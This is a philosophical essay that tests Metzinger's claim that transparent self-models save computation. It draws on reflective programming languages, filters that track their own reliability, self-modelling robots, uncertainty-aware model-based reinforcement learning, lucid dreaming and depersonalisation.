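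A useful pixel would light up only when the schema was likely to be wrong. One part of the network would have to detect these likely errors, perhaps by comparing the schema with the noise-free patch in the picture, and another part would have to steer using the picture instead of the schema. Both parts would need extra computing resources, which the one-pixel comparison leaves out.

The reply shows that a bare label is useless to a system that cannot act on it. It is weaker where the system already has the necessary machinery for other purposes. The driver who reaches the river needed eyes and the ability to find another route before she bought a map, so the one fixed fact that it is a map is enough to stop her driving on in search of the bridge. A person who learns that the felt position of her arm is an estimate can likewise check it by looking. The catching network received a picture as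 well as a schema, so it already had a second source of information about its spotlight, but it could not change how much it relied on each during a game.

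## What it costs to represent a model as a model

How much computation opacity takes depends on what the system represents about its self-model. Take an invented robot whose self-model consists of 50 variables, such as joint angles, segment lengths and battery charge, each stored as one number. Its designers could make the model opaque by adding any of these:

| Addition | Extra numbers | New total |
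|---|---|---|
| One flag that marks the model as a model | 1 | 51 |
| A confidence value for each variable | 50 | 100 |
| A record of ten processing stages of 1,000 units each | 10,000 | 10,050 |

The flag makes the self-model 2% larger, the confidence values double its size, and the record makes it about 200 times as large. Other designs fall in between. If the robot kept 15 complete candidate models, as Bongard's four-legged robot did, it would store 700 extra numbers. If it recorded how strongly the errors in each pair of variables are correlated, it would store 1,225 extra numbers (50 × 49 / 2). Premise 3 of the efficiency argument, that representing a self-model as a model takes extra resources, is true of all these designs, but the largest addition is 10,000 times the smallest.

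Metzinger defines opacity by whether attention can reach earlier stages of processing, which is closest to the last row of the table. The robot would not have to do its processing twice, because it already goes through the ten stages to compute its 50 numbers. It would need extra resources to keep the intermediate results instead of overwriting them, and to make them available to the rest of the system. If the robot updates its model 100 times a second, a full record of one second contains a million numbers. If it keeps only the latest update and attends to one stage at a time, it stores 10,000 numbers and examines 1,000 of them.

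The robot needs memory to store the confidence values and processing to keep them up to date. Whether they are worth it depends on what the robot does with them.

### The regress

Metzinger's main argument about computational demands concerns regress rather than storage. A system that models its own modelling would then have to model that modelling too, and so on. To stop this regress, he argues, the system needs an object that it cannot recognise as a model. He calls this the "principle of necessary self-reification", because the system reifies its self-model by treating it as a self.

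The robot's 50 numbers describe its body. A second model might describe the process that produces these numbers. The robot would be running this second model too, so a complete self-model would need a third model to describe that, and so on without end. If the self-model doesn't have to be complete, the series can stop at any point.

The simplest way to stop the regress is to build a fixed number of levels. A robot with only a body model and confidence values has two. The confidence values are then transparent, because nothing in the robot represents them as possibly wrong. Metzinger therefore seems to be right that a stack of levels has to end in one that the system doesn't represent as possibly wrong. But the regress gives no reason for the transparent level to be the body model rather than the confidence values.

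The levels can also continue but get smaller. If each level takes a fraction *r* of the resources of the one below, and *r* is less than 1, the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) times the first level alone. This is about 1.11 when *r* is 0.1, 2 when *r* is 0.5, and 10 when *r* is 0.9. When *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, which is the case Metzinger fears.

The value of *r* depends on the kind of opacity. If the robot stored only five confidence values, one for each of four limbs and one for the trunk, *r* would be 0.1. At that ratio the next level would have half a number to store, so in practice the series would end there. If the robot instead recorded all the processing behind its body model, the second level would be 200 times the size of the first, and a record of how it made that record might be larger still. The regress is therefore a much more serious problem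 for a system that tries to keep a full account of its own processing than for one that only tracks how far to trust its results.

Finally, a system can wait to create a level until it needs one. A runner may not ask herself how sure she is about her knee until a doctor contradicts her, and she may never ask how well she judges her own certainty. She could ask if necessary, but until then the higher level uses no resources.

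### A program that contains its own description

One might still suspect that a finite system can't contain a full description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a result, now known as Kleene's recursion theorem, which removes this worry for computer programs. The trick behind it also works in English:

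Write out the following phrase and then repeat it in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase and then repeat it in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including its quoted half. The instruction contains a copy of only one half of itself, since it couldn't contain a copy of the whole, and the person following it uses that copy twice.

Kleene's theorem extends this to any computation. Let *g* be any procedure that takes a program's text and some input *x*. Then some program *e* does what *g* would do with *e*'s own text, so *e*(*x*) = *g*(*e*, *x*). For example, if *g* counts the lines of a program, there is a program that counts its own lines. A program can therefore obtain and use its own description without regress.

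However, having the description does not make it quick to use. Suppose a chess program takes a minute to choose a move, and a full copy of it is used to predict that move in advance. On the same computer, the copy also takes at least a minute, so the prediction saves no time. If predicting its own choice is one of the steps in the program, the copy has to start by running another copy, which has to start by running a third, and so on without any copy choosing a move.

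To predict its own move in less than a minute, the program needs a shortcut, such as the rule that it usually castles in positions like this one. Such a rule leaves out most of the calculation, so it will sometimes be wrong. The need to save time is a good reason for a self-model to be schematic, but it also makes it fallible.

### A language with an endless tower

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith designed 3-Lisp, a programming language whose programs can inspect and change the way they run. His paper *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984) argues that to reason about itself, a system needs a description of itself that is connected to what it is doing. Without that connection, the description is as useless as a drunk's lecture on the evils of drink when he doesn't notice that he is talking about himself. Smith also describes someone who capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore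 to work out what went wrong. She needs to know what she was doing when the canoe capsized, her conclusions must be able to change how she paddles, and she needs a place away from the rapids to think.

In many languages, a program called an interpreter runs other programs by reading each expression and carrying it out. The interpreter records the value of every name and what remains to be done after the current step. The running program normally has no access to these records. In 3-Lisp, a programmer can define a procedure that runs as part of the interpreter and receives both records, along with the expressions it has to work on. One of Smith's examples checks whether a name has a value yet. Another ends the computation by discarding the rest of it.

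The 3-Lisp interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, so a second copy of the interpreter has to run it, a third copy has to run the second, and so on. This is Metzinger's regress in the design of a working language. Smith compares it with recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. Recursion also looks viciously circular to beginners, but programmers now use it routinely.

Jim des Rivières and Smith (1984), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, explain how an ordinary computer can behave as if the whole tower were running. They number the user's program level 0, its interpreter level 1, the interpreter of that interpreter level 2, and so on. For an ordinary program, level 1 processes the program itself, while each higher level processes only the standard code of the interpreter below it. Des Rivières and Smith call these higher levels "boring", and a conventional implementation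 can produce the same results without creating any of them.

If the program puts some of its own code into the interpreter at level 1, level 2 is no longer boring, because it has to process that code. Des Rivières and Smith define a program's degree of introspection as the number of the highest level that isn't boring. Ordinary programs have degree 1, and this one has degree 2. A program of degree *n* needs *n* − 1 levels of interpreter that actually run, and the conventional implementation underneath them does the work of all the other levels.

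It is usually impossible to tell a program's degree in advance. The simplest solution is to start with no extra levels and restart the computation with one more each time the program needs it. The better solution is to create the new level in the state it would have reached if it had been running from the start. Des Rivières (1984), in an earlier summary under the same title, explains why this is possible. The interpreter doesn't accumulate records as it runs its own code, so a level that has run only standard code is always in the same state at the points where the implementation may need to create it. When the program returns to standard code, the implementation can drop the level. According to Smith, this takes about 50 lines of code.

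A 3-Lisp program can still regress endlessly if it keeps calling for another level, just as a recursive program never finishes if it keeps calling itself. But this is a fault in the particular program, and other programs can use as many levels as they need and then stop.

Each extra level that actually runs slows the program down, and des Rivières and Smith note that interpretation typically slows programs by orders of magnitude. The total slowdown depends on how much of the work uses the extra level. If the level makes work ten times slower, a program that uses it all the time takes ten times as long, while a program that needs it for 1% of its work takes 0.99 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 times as long, or only 9% longer.

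3-Lisp's description of itself is schematic, even with its endless tower. The interpreter program describes how names get their values and in what order things happen, but not how the computer stores data, handles errors or communicates with the user. Smith treats which aspects of the process to make explicit as the designer's choice. So reflection doesn't require a system to represent everything about itself.

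3-Lisp is an imperfect comparison for self-models because its interpreter runs according to its own description, so the description can't be out of date the way the factory robot's record of its arm was. A 3-Lisp program gets access to its own processing, but it doesn't have to work out how reliable its self-description is. A system that models its body would also have to work out how reliable that model is.

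### Measured overheads

Many widely used languages have milder forms of reflection. In an ordinary procedure call, the programmer writes the procedure's name into the program. In a reflective call, the program works out the name while it runs, so it has to treat one of its own parts as data. Marr, Seaton and Ducasse (2015) measured how much time this takes in *Zero-Overhead Metaprogramming*.

In Java, reflective calls took about six times as long as direct ones with one standard method and up to seven times with another. Dynamic proxies, which stand in for other objects and forward calls to them, had an overhead of 6.5 times. PyPy, a fast implementation of Python, had no measurable overhead for either reflective calls or proxies. But when Marr and colleagues used proxies to let a program redefine what its own procedure calls do, PyPy had an overhead of 49%. Much of this came from checks that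 the program repeated inside its busiest loop, even though nothing had changed.

These tests used tiny procedures that did little more than read a number and add it to another, so nearly all the time went into the calls themselves. A program that did more work in each procedure would lose a smaller share of its time. Reflection can still be a burden in practice. Marr and colleagues describe a Ruby library for reading Photoshop images that used a reflective call to pick one of about 14 ways of combining colours. The call was so slow that developers produced a version with the critical parts rewritten in C, which was faster but harder to maintain. They removed reflection to gain speed, which is a small example of the pressure the efficiency argument is about.

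Marr and colleagues then showed that much of this overhead came from how the languages had been implemented. A reflective call can name any procedure, but in practice it usually names one of a few. They had the language store a short list of the names already used at each call, along with the procedures they referred to. When a name recurs, the language only has to match it against the list, and the compiler can treat the call much like a direct one. They report that this technique removed the overhead entirely, even where programs could redefine their own behaviour without restriction.

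The saving depends on the program behaving in much the same way from one moment to the next. A body usually does too, so a brain might also be able to keep its self-model open to revision using very little computation in normal conditions. But a reflective call only has to find the right procedure, not judge whether a representation is accurate, so the figures are better evidence of how much computation it takes to access a self-model than of how much it takes to question one.

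### Deciding how long to think

A similar regress arises when a system has to decide how long to deliberate. A chess player short of time must weigh the chance of finding a better move against the minutes she will lose. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated this as a decision like any other. In their account, the value of a further computation is the expected improvement in the choice of action, minus the value of the time it takes. Suppose more thought has a 20% chance of finding a move 5 points better than the current favourite. The expected improvement is 1 point, so if the time is worth 0.4 points, the player should keep thinking.

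But estimating the 20% also takes time. If she first had to work out whether the estimate was worth making, she would need to ask the same question about that calculation, and she might lose on time before she considered a single move.

Russell and Wefald's programs avoided this by making a rough estimate at one level without deliberating about whether to make it. For instance, a program could assess each step of computation as if it had to act immediately afterwards. This assumption is often false, since the program may well go on to compute more, but it makes the estimate quick enough to be useful.

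Bounded optimality, which Russell later developed with Devika Subramanian, explains why such a shortcut can be rational. It compares whole programs rather than judging whether each step of reasoning is optimal. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the average success of a program *l* running on a machine *M* in an environment *E*. The program is bounded optimal if no other program that can run on *M* has a higher *V*. *V* already accounts for any time a program spends reasoning about its own reasoning, because that time affects how well the program does.

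On this view, a system can follow a rule for when to doubt itself without having to justify the rule. For example, a robot might check its body model whenever its gripper misses by more than a centimetre. It doesn't have to calculate whether a centimetre is the right threshold, because an engineer or a selection process has already compared the results of different thresholds.

Bounded optimality doesn't favour transparency in general, because the best program may take its self-model at face value or check it often, depending on the machine and environment. It is a standard for judging programs, so it doesn't guarantee that natural selection or training will find the best one.

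### The costs that remain

Opacity takes extra time, but mainly while the system is examining its self-model. A system that does so only when necessary must still check constantly whether it is necessary. 3-Lisp does this at a handful of places in its interpreter, while Bongard's robot had to compare ten sensor readings with the values its model predicted. The delay may be a larger problem than the energy used. An animal that has slipped on a branch has no time to examine its body model before it grabs another branch, however little energy the examination would take.

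A system that keeps detailed traces of its processing needs a significant amount of memory. Flags and confidence values need far less. A system that reconstructs a level on demand, as 3-Lisp does, can avoid storing that level beforehand.

The third drawback is complexity, because an opaque self-model has more parts that can fail or interfere with one another. Des Rivières and Smith warn that once a program has run its own code at a higher level, it may have left a "time bomb" there that goes off much later. An implementation that drops the level must therefore be able to return to it. But they also suggest that a reflective design can make a complete language and its debugging tools easier to build.

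Later researchers found simpler designs. Mitchell Wand and Daniel Friedman showed that a useful kind of reflection needs no tower, then set out to explain Smith's tower in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (1988). In *Reification without Evaluation* (1988), Alan Bawden argued that anyone can build an infinite tower with some common sense and "one simple trick". His interpreter keeps the part that evaluates expressions entirely separate from the part that produces the tower.

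These designers knew what they wanted to build. In nature, an opaque self-model would have had to evolve through a series of variants, none of which could be too harmful, so complexity may have been a much greater obstacle for evolution than for engineers. If so, opacity could have been rare among our ancestors even though it takes few resources to run once it exists. That would fit better with Metzinger's more cautious claim in 2004, that brains were under no pressure to overcome naive realism, than with his later claim that transparency spread because it saved computation.

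## What a system gains by treating its self-model as fallible

Premise 4 of the efficiency argument is that knowing its self-model is fallible benefits a system too little to justify the resources this knowledge takes. We can calculate that benefit for a simple machine.

### A joint and its sensor

Suppose a robot tracks the angle of one of its own joints. At every step the joint slips by a random amount with a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here in squared degrees.) A sensor measures the angle with a random error of variance 2. After each reading, the robot moves its estimate some fraction of the way towards the reading. This fraction is the correction weight *K*. If *K* = 1, the robot adopts the reading as its new estimate, and if *K* = 0, it ignores the reading.

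Let *S* be the mean squared error of the estimate just after a correction. The joint then slips, which raises the error to *S* + 1. The next correction removes a share *K* of the old error but lets in the same share of the sensor's error. Once the error has settled down,

*S* = (1 − *K*)²(*S* + 1) + 2*K*².

With *K* = 0.5 this gives *S* = 1, and no other fixed weight does better.

Suppose dirt gets into the sensor and its noise variance rises to 12. If the robot keeps its weight at 0.5, its mean squared error rises to 4.33. The best weight is now 0.25, which gives a mean squared error of 3. A filter that tracks its own reliability and moves to the new weight reduces the mean squared error by 31%, which lowers the typical error from about 2.1 degrees to 1.7.

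Storing a confidence value is not enough to get this benefit. The Kalman filter, the standard tool for such problems, calculates the variance of its own error and sets its weight accordingly, but it relies on noise levels that an engineer has supplied. If the engineer's figure for the sensor is still 2, the filter keeps its weight at 0.5 and still calculates an error variance of 1 when the real value is 4.33. To detect the change, it has to compare its predictions with the readings.

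The average squared gap between prediction and reading is 4 with the clean sensor and 17.33 with the dirty one. Such a jump is easy to notice, but it doesn't identify the cause. The gap would be just as large if the sensor were fine and the joint had come loose, so that it slipped with variance 11 instead of 1. The robot should then trust the sensor more, and a filter that blamed the sensor would make things much worse:

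| What has happened | Error at weight 0.5 | Error at weight 0.25 | Best weight and its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.57 | 0.5, error 1 |
| Dirty sensor | 4.33 | 3 | 0.25, error 3 |
| Loose joint | 4.33 | 14.43 | 0.86, error 1.73 |

The gain from 4.33 to 3 thus assumes that the filter detects the change correctly. The filter can distinguish the two faults because successive gaps tend to have opposite signs when the sensor is dirty and the same sign when the joint is loose. But this pattern takes a run of readings to appear, and a short run can lead to the wrong diagnosis.

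While nothing changes, the fixed filter is as accurate as one that tracks its reliability, takes less computation, and never raises a false alarm. Suppose the sensor is dirty 10% of the time, in long spells. A filter that switches whenever the sensor is dirty, and only then, reduces the average error by 0.13. If it also switches to 0.25 by mistake during 20% of the time when the sensor is clean, the mistakes add back 0.10. At 30%, it does worse than the fixed filter even before counting the extra computation.

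The computation grows quickly with the size of the self-model. Errors in different variables can be linked, as when a wrong shoulder angle also puts the elbow and wrist in the wrong place. To track reliability fully, a robot with *n* variables has to store a variance for each one and a covariance for each pair, or *n*(*n* + 1)/2 extra numbers. For 100 variables, that is 5,050. Storing only the 100 variances would leave out the links between errors.

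### Is a variance about the model or the world?

A defender of transparency could reply that the better filter still doesn't represent its self-model as a model. Perhaps its variance is just a vaguer claim about the joint. Someone who knows that a fair die's rolls have a variance of 2.9 has a correct belief about how dice behave, and she isn't doubting her model of the die.

Engineers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and disappears as the data become unlimited (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026, *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*). The die's variance is aleatoric, since more rolls won't make the next one easier to predict.

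In the joint example, the slip variance of 1 describes the joint, while the error variance of 3 describes how the robot's estimate relates to the joint, which has one definite angle at any moment. A second robot with a better sensor could have a smaller error variance for the same joint. Even so, one can read the first robot's estimate and variance together as a claim about the world, that the angle is probably within a few degrees of 30.

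The functional test is how the system uses the variance. If a large variance only makes the robot keep its arm further from obstacles, the robot could equally well be responding to a shaking arm. If it takes another reading or consults a camera, it is treating its estimate as something that better evidence would improve. A system that distinguishes physical variation from uncertainty in its own estimate, and responds differently to each, has usable information that its model may be wrong.

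This is a very limited form of meta-representation. The filter has no general concept of a representation, and it treats only one part of its self-model as fallible. When the sensor gets dirty, the better filter gives more weight to its prediction and less to new readings. It revises an assumption about the sensor, and that assumption belongs to its self-model because the sensor is part of the robot.

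### Robots that test models of their own bodies

The four-legged robot that Bongard built with Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson in 2006 faced a harder problem, because it had to work out its own shape. It did this by choosing movements for which its 15 candidate self-models predicted different results. Bongard told Scientific American that a damaged planetary rover can't make hundreds of thousands of trial movements, since it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

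The team compared this method with two others that also built rival models but moved at random. Each method had 16 movements and about 250,000 internal simulations per attempt, so their resources were roughly equal. Using disagreement, the robot worked out how its parts were connected in 13 of 30 attempts, compared with 7 and 8 for the other two methods. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

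The results after damage are clearer. The team removed the lower part of one leg, which left it 9.7 cm long, and each method then estimated the new length. The average error was 2.2 cm for the method that used disagreement and 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the other two. Since all three methods had rival models, the gain came from using the disagreement between those models to decide what to do next.

The robot could not check directly whether a self-model was right, but it could calculate how much its models disagreed. Across the 30 attempts, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.425 with the real error, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so it was a helpful but unreliable guide. Much of the self-model was also fixed. After the damage, the robot could revise its estimates of its limbs' sizes but not its assumptions about how they were connected.

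Machine Design's *Self-aware robot adapts to injury* quotes Lipson as saying that the robot has many models of itself, which compete to explain its past experiences. Each model simulates a body, and nothing inside it marks it as one candidate among several. Only the search program compares the models, but that program is part of the robot's control system, and its results determine how the legs move. So it makes sense to say that the robot itself treats its models as models, just as we say that a person doubts her memory even if only part of her brain does the doubting.

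A better reason for hesitation is that the robot uses its doubt only to guide the search for a better model. The doubt doesn't make it walk more slowly near an edge or ask for help, so its self-model is functionally opaque for only one kind of behaviour.

### Does complexity increase the benefit?

*On the origins of self-modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) measured how the value of a self-model changes with the complexity of the body. The study used six simulated robots with different numbers of degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways of moving. For each robot, one program learned a task directly from recorded movements, while another used the same amount of data to learn a self-model and then practised the task inside it. With 1,000 recorded states, the percentage improvement from having a self-model rose approximately linearly with the number of degrees of freedom (*R*²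 = 0.90).

The paper also reports a 3,000% improvement on a real four-legged robot with 12 motors. The percentage is so large partly because the robot never managed to walk forward without the self-model.

This is good evidence for premise 2, that a self-model helps a system to control its behaviour. It doesn't count against premise 4. In the main experiments, the program practised inside a single self-model and treated its predictions as accurate, yet the simulated robots learned to walk and jump. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the advantage they measured may have contributed to the origin of self-awareness, but that advantage comes from having a self-model at all. A more complex body has more parts that can bend or wear out, so doubting the self-model might also be more useful, but they did not test that.

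Later work on damage is more directly relevant to treating a self-model as fallible. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, had a robot arm with four joints learn from camera images which points in space its body would fill at given joint angles. They then fitted a bent segment, the same fault that caused the factory arm described earlier to fail. The self-model's predictions stopped matching the camera images, but matched again after retraining on new images. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) report in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* that a walking robot with 12 degrees of freedom could detect damaged parts using a camera on its own body.

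*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learns which of several bodies in view is its own by finding the one that moves when it sends a command. It then builds a three-dimensional model of that body, which it can check and update later.

These robots face the same diagnostic problem as the joint filter. A robot that mistakes a bad image for a bent arm would replace a good self-model with a worse one. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blurred or noisy images made existing systems worse at predicting the shape of the robot's body and at recovering from damage. Cleaning up the images and separating the robot from the background restored most of the performance.

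A damaged robot can also recover without modelling its body, by looking for movements that still work. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes self-modelling as needing a lot of data but able to handle very large changes. Methods that adapt the controls directly often assume that the damaged robot still behaves much like the simulation of the intact one. So a robot may not need to treat its self-model as fallible to recover from a small fault.

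### Planners that find their model's errors

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding success. Training in the real world is slow and can break a robot, so engineers often train the policy inside a learned model that predicts the results of its actions. For a walking robot, much of this model is a self-model, since it predicts the robot's own joint angles, speeds and forces.

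The dirt in the joint sensor had nothing to do with the filter's weaknesses. In reinforcement learning, however, training favours actions the model predicts will do well, including those that look good only because the model is wrong. Engineers call this model exploitation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a slightly wrong model can become dangerously wrong once a policy is optimised against it.

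The problem arises even if the model is right on average. Suppose a planner compares 100 actions that all have a true value of 0, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the action with the highest prediction, so on average it overestimates that action's value by about 2.5. More search increases this overestimate, to about 3.9 with 10,000 actions.

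*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks a worse policy above a better one. Formally, this means that *J*(*π*₁) > *J*(*π*₂) but *J*′(*π*₂) > *J*′(*π*₁) for some policies *π*₁ and *π*₂, where *J*(*π*) is the average long-run reward of a policy *π* in the real environment and *J*′(*π*) is the reward that the model predicts. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, unless the model ranks all of them correctly or treats them all as equal.

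A single reversed pair of policies is enough to make a model exploitable, even if the two policies are almost equally good, so the theorem doesn't show that every imperfect model leads to disaster. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead the system plans, within which it can avoid reversals above a chosen size.

### Using disagreement as a warning

A common defence is to train an ensemble, a group of models fitted to different samples of the same data. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. The average squared distance of their predictions from the mean prediction is an estimate *u* of epistemic uncertainty. These systems mostly use disagreement to decide what to avoid, whereas Bongard's robot used it to choose what to test next.

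Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tried this with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Their model made five predictions of the next observation and subtracted a penalty from the reward *r* when these disagreed:

adjusted reward = *r* − *λu*.

The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. When *λ* was 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards inside the model but often collided with things or failed to walk in tests outside it. When *λ* was 2 or more, the robot often stood still, because it had learned to stay where the predictions were reliable. At *λ* = 1 it walked well. Another policy, trained on about an hour of data from the real robot without a physics simulator, also worked on that robot.

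In these results, both overconfidence and excessive doubt do measurable harm. The results depend on *u* being a good measure of error. In this case, *u* closely followed the growth of the real prediction error, while the estimate of randomness in the environment stayed low.

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more direct test. The method tries to improve a policy that already works by planning ahead with learned models, but stops a simulated sequence where the models' predictions differ. In that setting, planning without this check made the robot perform worse than it had with the original policy.

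Frauenknecht and colleagues likewise end a simulated sequence when its uncertainty passes a threshold, or when many small uncertainties have added up. The Mini Wheelbot, an unstable robot that balances like a unicycle, learned to race with this method after 11 minutes of real movement and substantially outperformed a conventional controller. This shows that the method works on a robot that is hard to control, but comparing it with a different type of controller doesn't show how much of the success came from the uncertainty estimate.

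The amount of extra computation depends on the design. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) compares an ensemble of five prediction heads, small networks that each make a prediction, with a method that runs the model ten times while randomly switching off parts of it. Li and colleagues also used five heads on top of one shared network, which takes far less computation than five full models.

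A robot can learn from a self-model that it treats as fallible and then act without any information about that model's reliability. In Li and colleagues' design, the finished policy receives the robot's movements, joint positions and commands, but no uncertainty estimate.

### Agents that learn without an uncertainty estimate

Some agents learn well inside a model without any penalty for uncertainty. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to imitate the players and then practised only inside a learned model of the game. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its games and found diamonds in 0.7%. The diamond rate is low, but finding a diamond takes a human player around 24,000 actions, and no earlier agent had done it without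 practising in the game.

The objective that trained this policy did not measure the model's uncertainty, but Hafner and colleagues guarded against the model's errors in two other ways. They penalised the policy for moving too far from its earlier imitation of human players, which kept it mostly in situations that the recordings covered. They also added slight noise to the model's past inputs to make it robust to its own small mistakes. Because the engineers built in these safeguards, the agent did not have to account for the model's fallibility itself. However, such a penalty also discourages unusual actions that the model predicts correctly.

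Frequent observation is another substitute, because a system that keeps collecting data can correct its model even if it never represents the model as doubtful. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step. When it was tested on swinging up a two-link pendulum, the rewards it predicted were close to those it received, probably because errors had little time to build up. In *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), a four-legged robot learned to walk in an hour of real practice. When the experimenters then pushed it, it took another ten minutes to learn to withstand the pushes or get up again quickly.

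Ensembles may help for reasons unrelated to doubt. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) argues that they mainly make the system's estimates of future reward change more smoothly from one situation to the next. When the researchers encouraged this smoothness directly, single-model systems outperformed those with an ensemble. So an ensemble's success doesn't by itself show that a system gains by representing its model as fallible. Better evidence comes from experiments like Li and colleagues', which keep the ensemble and vary how strongly the policy responds to disagreement among its models.

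In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question the penalty for uncertainty, but their agent still treats its model as uncertain. In their simplest example, an agent has data from one slot machine, which pays out half the time, and none from a second. An agent with a large enough penalty always plays the first machine. An agent without the penalty tries the second machine and stays with it if it pays better. If the second machine pays worse, the agent loses a little by trying it.

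On 33 larger datasets, the method performed about as well as leading cautious methods and set new records on 7. It often planned between 64 and 512 steps ahead. It dropped the penalty but kept the uncertainty estimate, ending simulated sequences when its models' predictions differed too much.

### When opacity pays

Opacity is beneficial when *p* × *g*, the probability of a correctable error times the gain from correcting it, exceeds *c*, the loss from representing the model as fallible. A stable body keeps *p* low, which favours taking the self-model at face value. Very rapid change can favour the same design. If the joint sensor switched between clean and dirty every few steps, the filter would be out of date by the time it detected the fault, and a fixed compromise weight might do better.

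The damage an error would do affects *g*. A robot vacuum cleaner that misjudges its width bumps into a chair and tries again, but a rover that misjudges its legs may never move again. If an error would lose 10,000 units and has a probability of 1 in 1,000, correcting it is worth 10 units on average, which can justify a good deal of checking. But doubt is useful only if it leads to something better than the original action, and a rover that stands still whenever it is unsure also fails its mission.

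Damage raises *p* suddenly. A robot can handle this as Bongard's did, by starting the computationally intensive search for a new self-model only when its sensor readings stop matching the current model's predictions. This works for a body that changes rarely but drastically, if the robot has a second source of information and enough time to use it.

Offline simulation favours opacity for two reasons. A system that is only planning has time to stop and compare models, so *c* is low. Searching through many imagined actions also makes *p* high, because the search tends to select actions that the model gets wrong. Once the system begins to move, it has less time to compare models, and each sensor reading gives it another chance to correct itself.

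## What happens in people when the self-model is noticed as a model

If transparency saves a brain much computation, people whose self-models become more opaque should have less capacity left for other tasks. They might react more slowly, make more mistakes or tire sooner. Lucid dreaming, depersonalisation and long-term meditation are the obvious cases to study, because people who experience them report that their world or self no longer seems simply real.

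Metzinger also predicts that if a person's conscious self-model became entirely opaque, her experience of being someone would disappear. On his theory, she feels like a self because she cannot tell herself apart from the content of her self-model. If she recognised all of that content as content, she would have nothing left to mistake for herself. His 2004 version adds that everything else about the conscious system must stay the same. That condition is hard to meet, because sleep, illness and years of practice also change many other things about the system.

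Losing the sense of being someone is different from running short of computing resources, and a person might lose it and still do mental arithmetic as well as before. The prediction is that selfhood disappears if the self-model becomes opaque, but selfhood could also disappear because the brain stopped producing much of a conscious self-model at all, which might even save computation.

### Lucid dreaming

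A lucid dreamer knows that she is dreaming, so nearly everything she experiences is opaque. But Metzinger points out that her own self, the one having the dream, still seems entirely real to her. He concludes that conscious experience may always need some minimum of transparency.

The dreamer's self-model is functionally less transparent than this suggests. If she steps off a roof because she knows her real legs are in bed, she is discounting the dreamed body when she judges what can hurt her. She may still feel that she is the one falling. So lucid dreaming can make part of a self-model functionally opaque while leaving the experience of selfhood intact.

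Metzinger also imagines a dreamer who recognises that she, the apparent subject of the dream, is a dream character. He calls this state "system-consciousness" because the system would have an opaque model of itself and no experience of being a self. It would test his prediction much better than ordinary lucid dreaming does, but he offers it as a possibility rather than a documented case.

Lucid dreams are a poor test of whether opacity reduces performance. The dreamer is lying in bed, and nothing bad happens if she reacts slowly to a dreamed car. It would also be hard to set the same task in lucid and ordinary dreams, since a sleeper who doesn't know she is dreaming is unlikely to remember agreeing to count to ten in her dream. People who have lucid dreams often, or who train themselves to have them, may already differ from other sleepers in memory or attention, so better performance by lucid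 dreamers would not show that opacity does not impair performance. Worse performance might reflect lighter sleep.

### Depersonalisation

People with depersonalisation feel detached from themselves. Metzinger describes patients who feel that they are robots or puppets and that their deliberate actions are no longer their own. In what he calls complete depersonalisation, the first-person perspective disappears, and the patient suffers distress and "functional deficits". Derealisation is a milder, related condition in which the surroundings seem dreamlike, for example just after a traffic accident.

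The efficiency argument would lead us to expect this pattern, in which the self-model stops seeming real and the person functions worse. But Metzinger gives no measurements of the deficits, and opacity is only one of several possible causes. Someone who is frightened by feeling like a robot has less attention to spare for a memory test. The accident or illness that caused the feeling could also impair memory directly. Comparing patients with healthy volunteers would not separate these causes, even if the difference between the groups were large.

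It also isn't clear that a depersonalised self-model is opaque. The feeling "I am a robot" is strange, but it isn't about a model. In the same article, Metzinger explains the loss of ownership as a failure to integrate some states into the self-model, so that the patient no longer experiences them as hers. This can happen without her representing the self-model as a representation. A patient who says she only feels like a robot, and knows she isn't one, is closer to the functional notion of opacity because she discounts the feeling when she decides what to believe.

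Metzinger compares these cases with mystical and religious experiences in which the first-person perspective also seems to vanish, but which people later describe as harmless and unthreatening. If both kinds of report are accurate, losing the sense of self does not always cause distress, so the distress in depersonalisation probably has some further cause. But people's reactions may affect where their experiences are reported. A person who is terrified by losing her sense of self may see a psychiatrist, while one who finds it blissful may write about it as a spiritual achievement.

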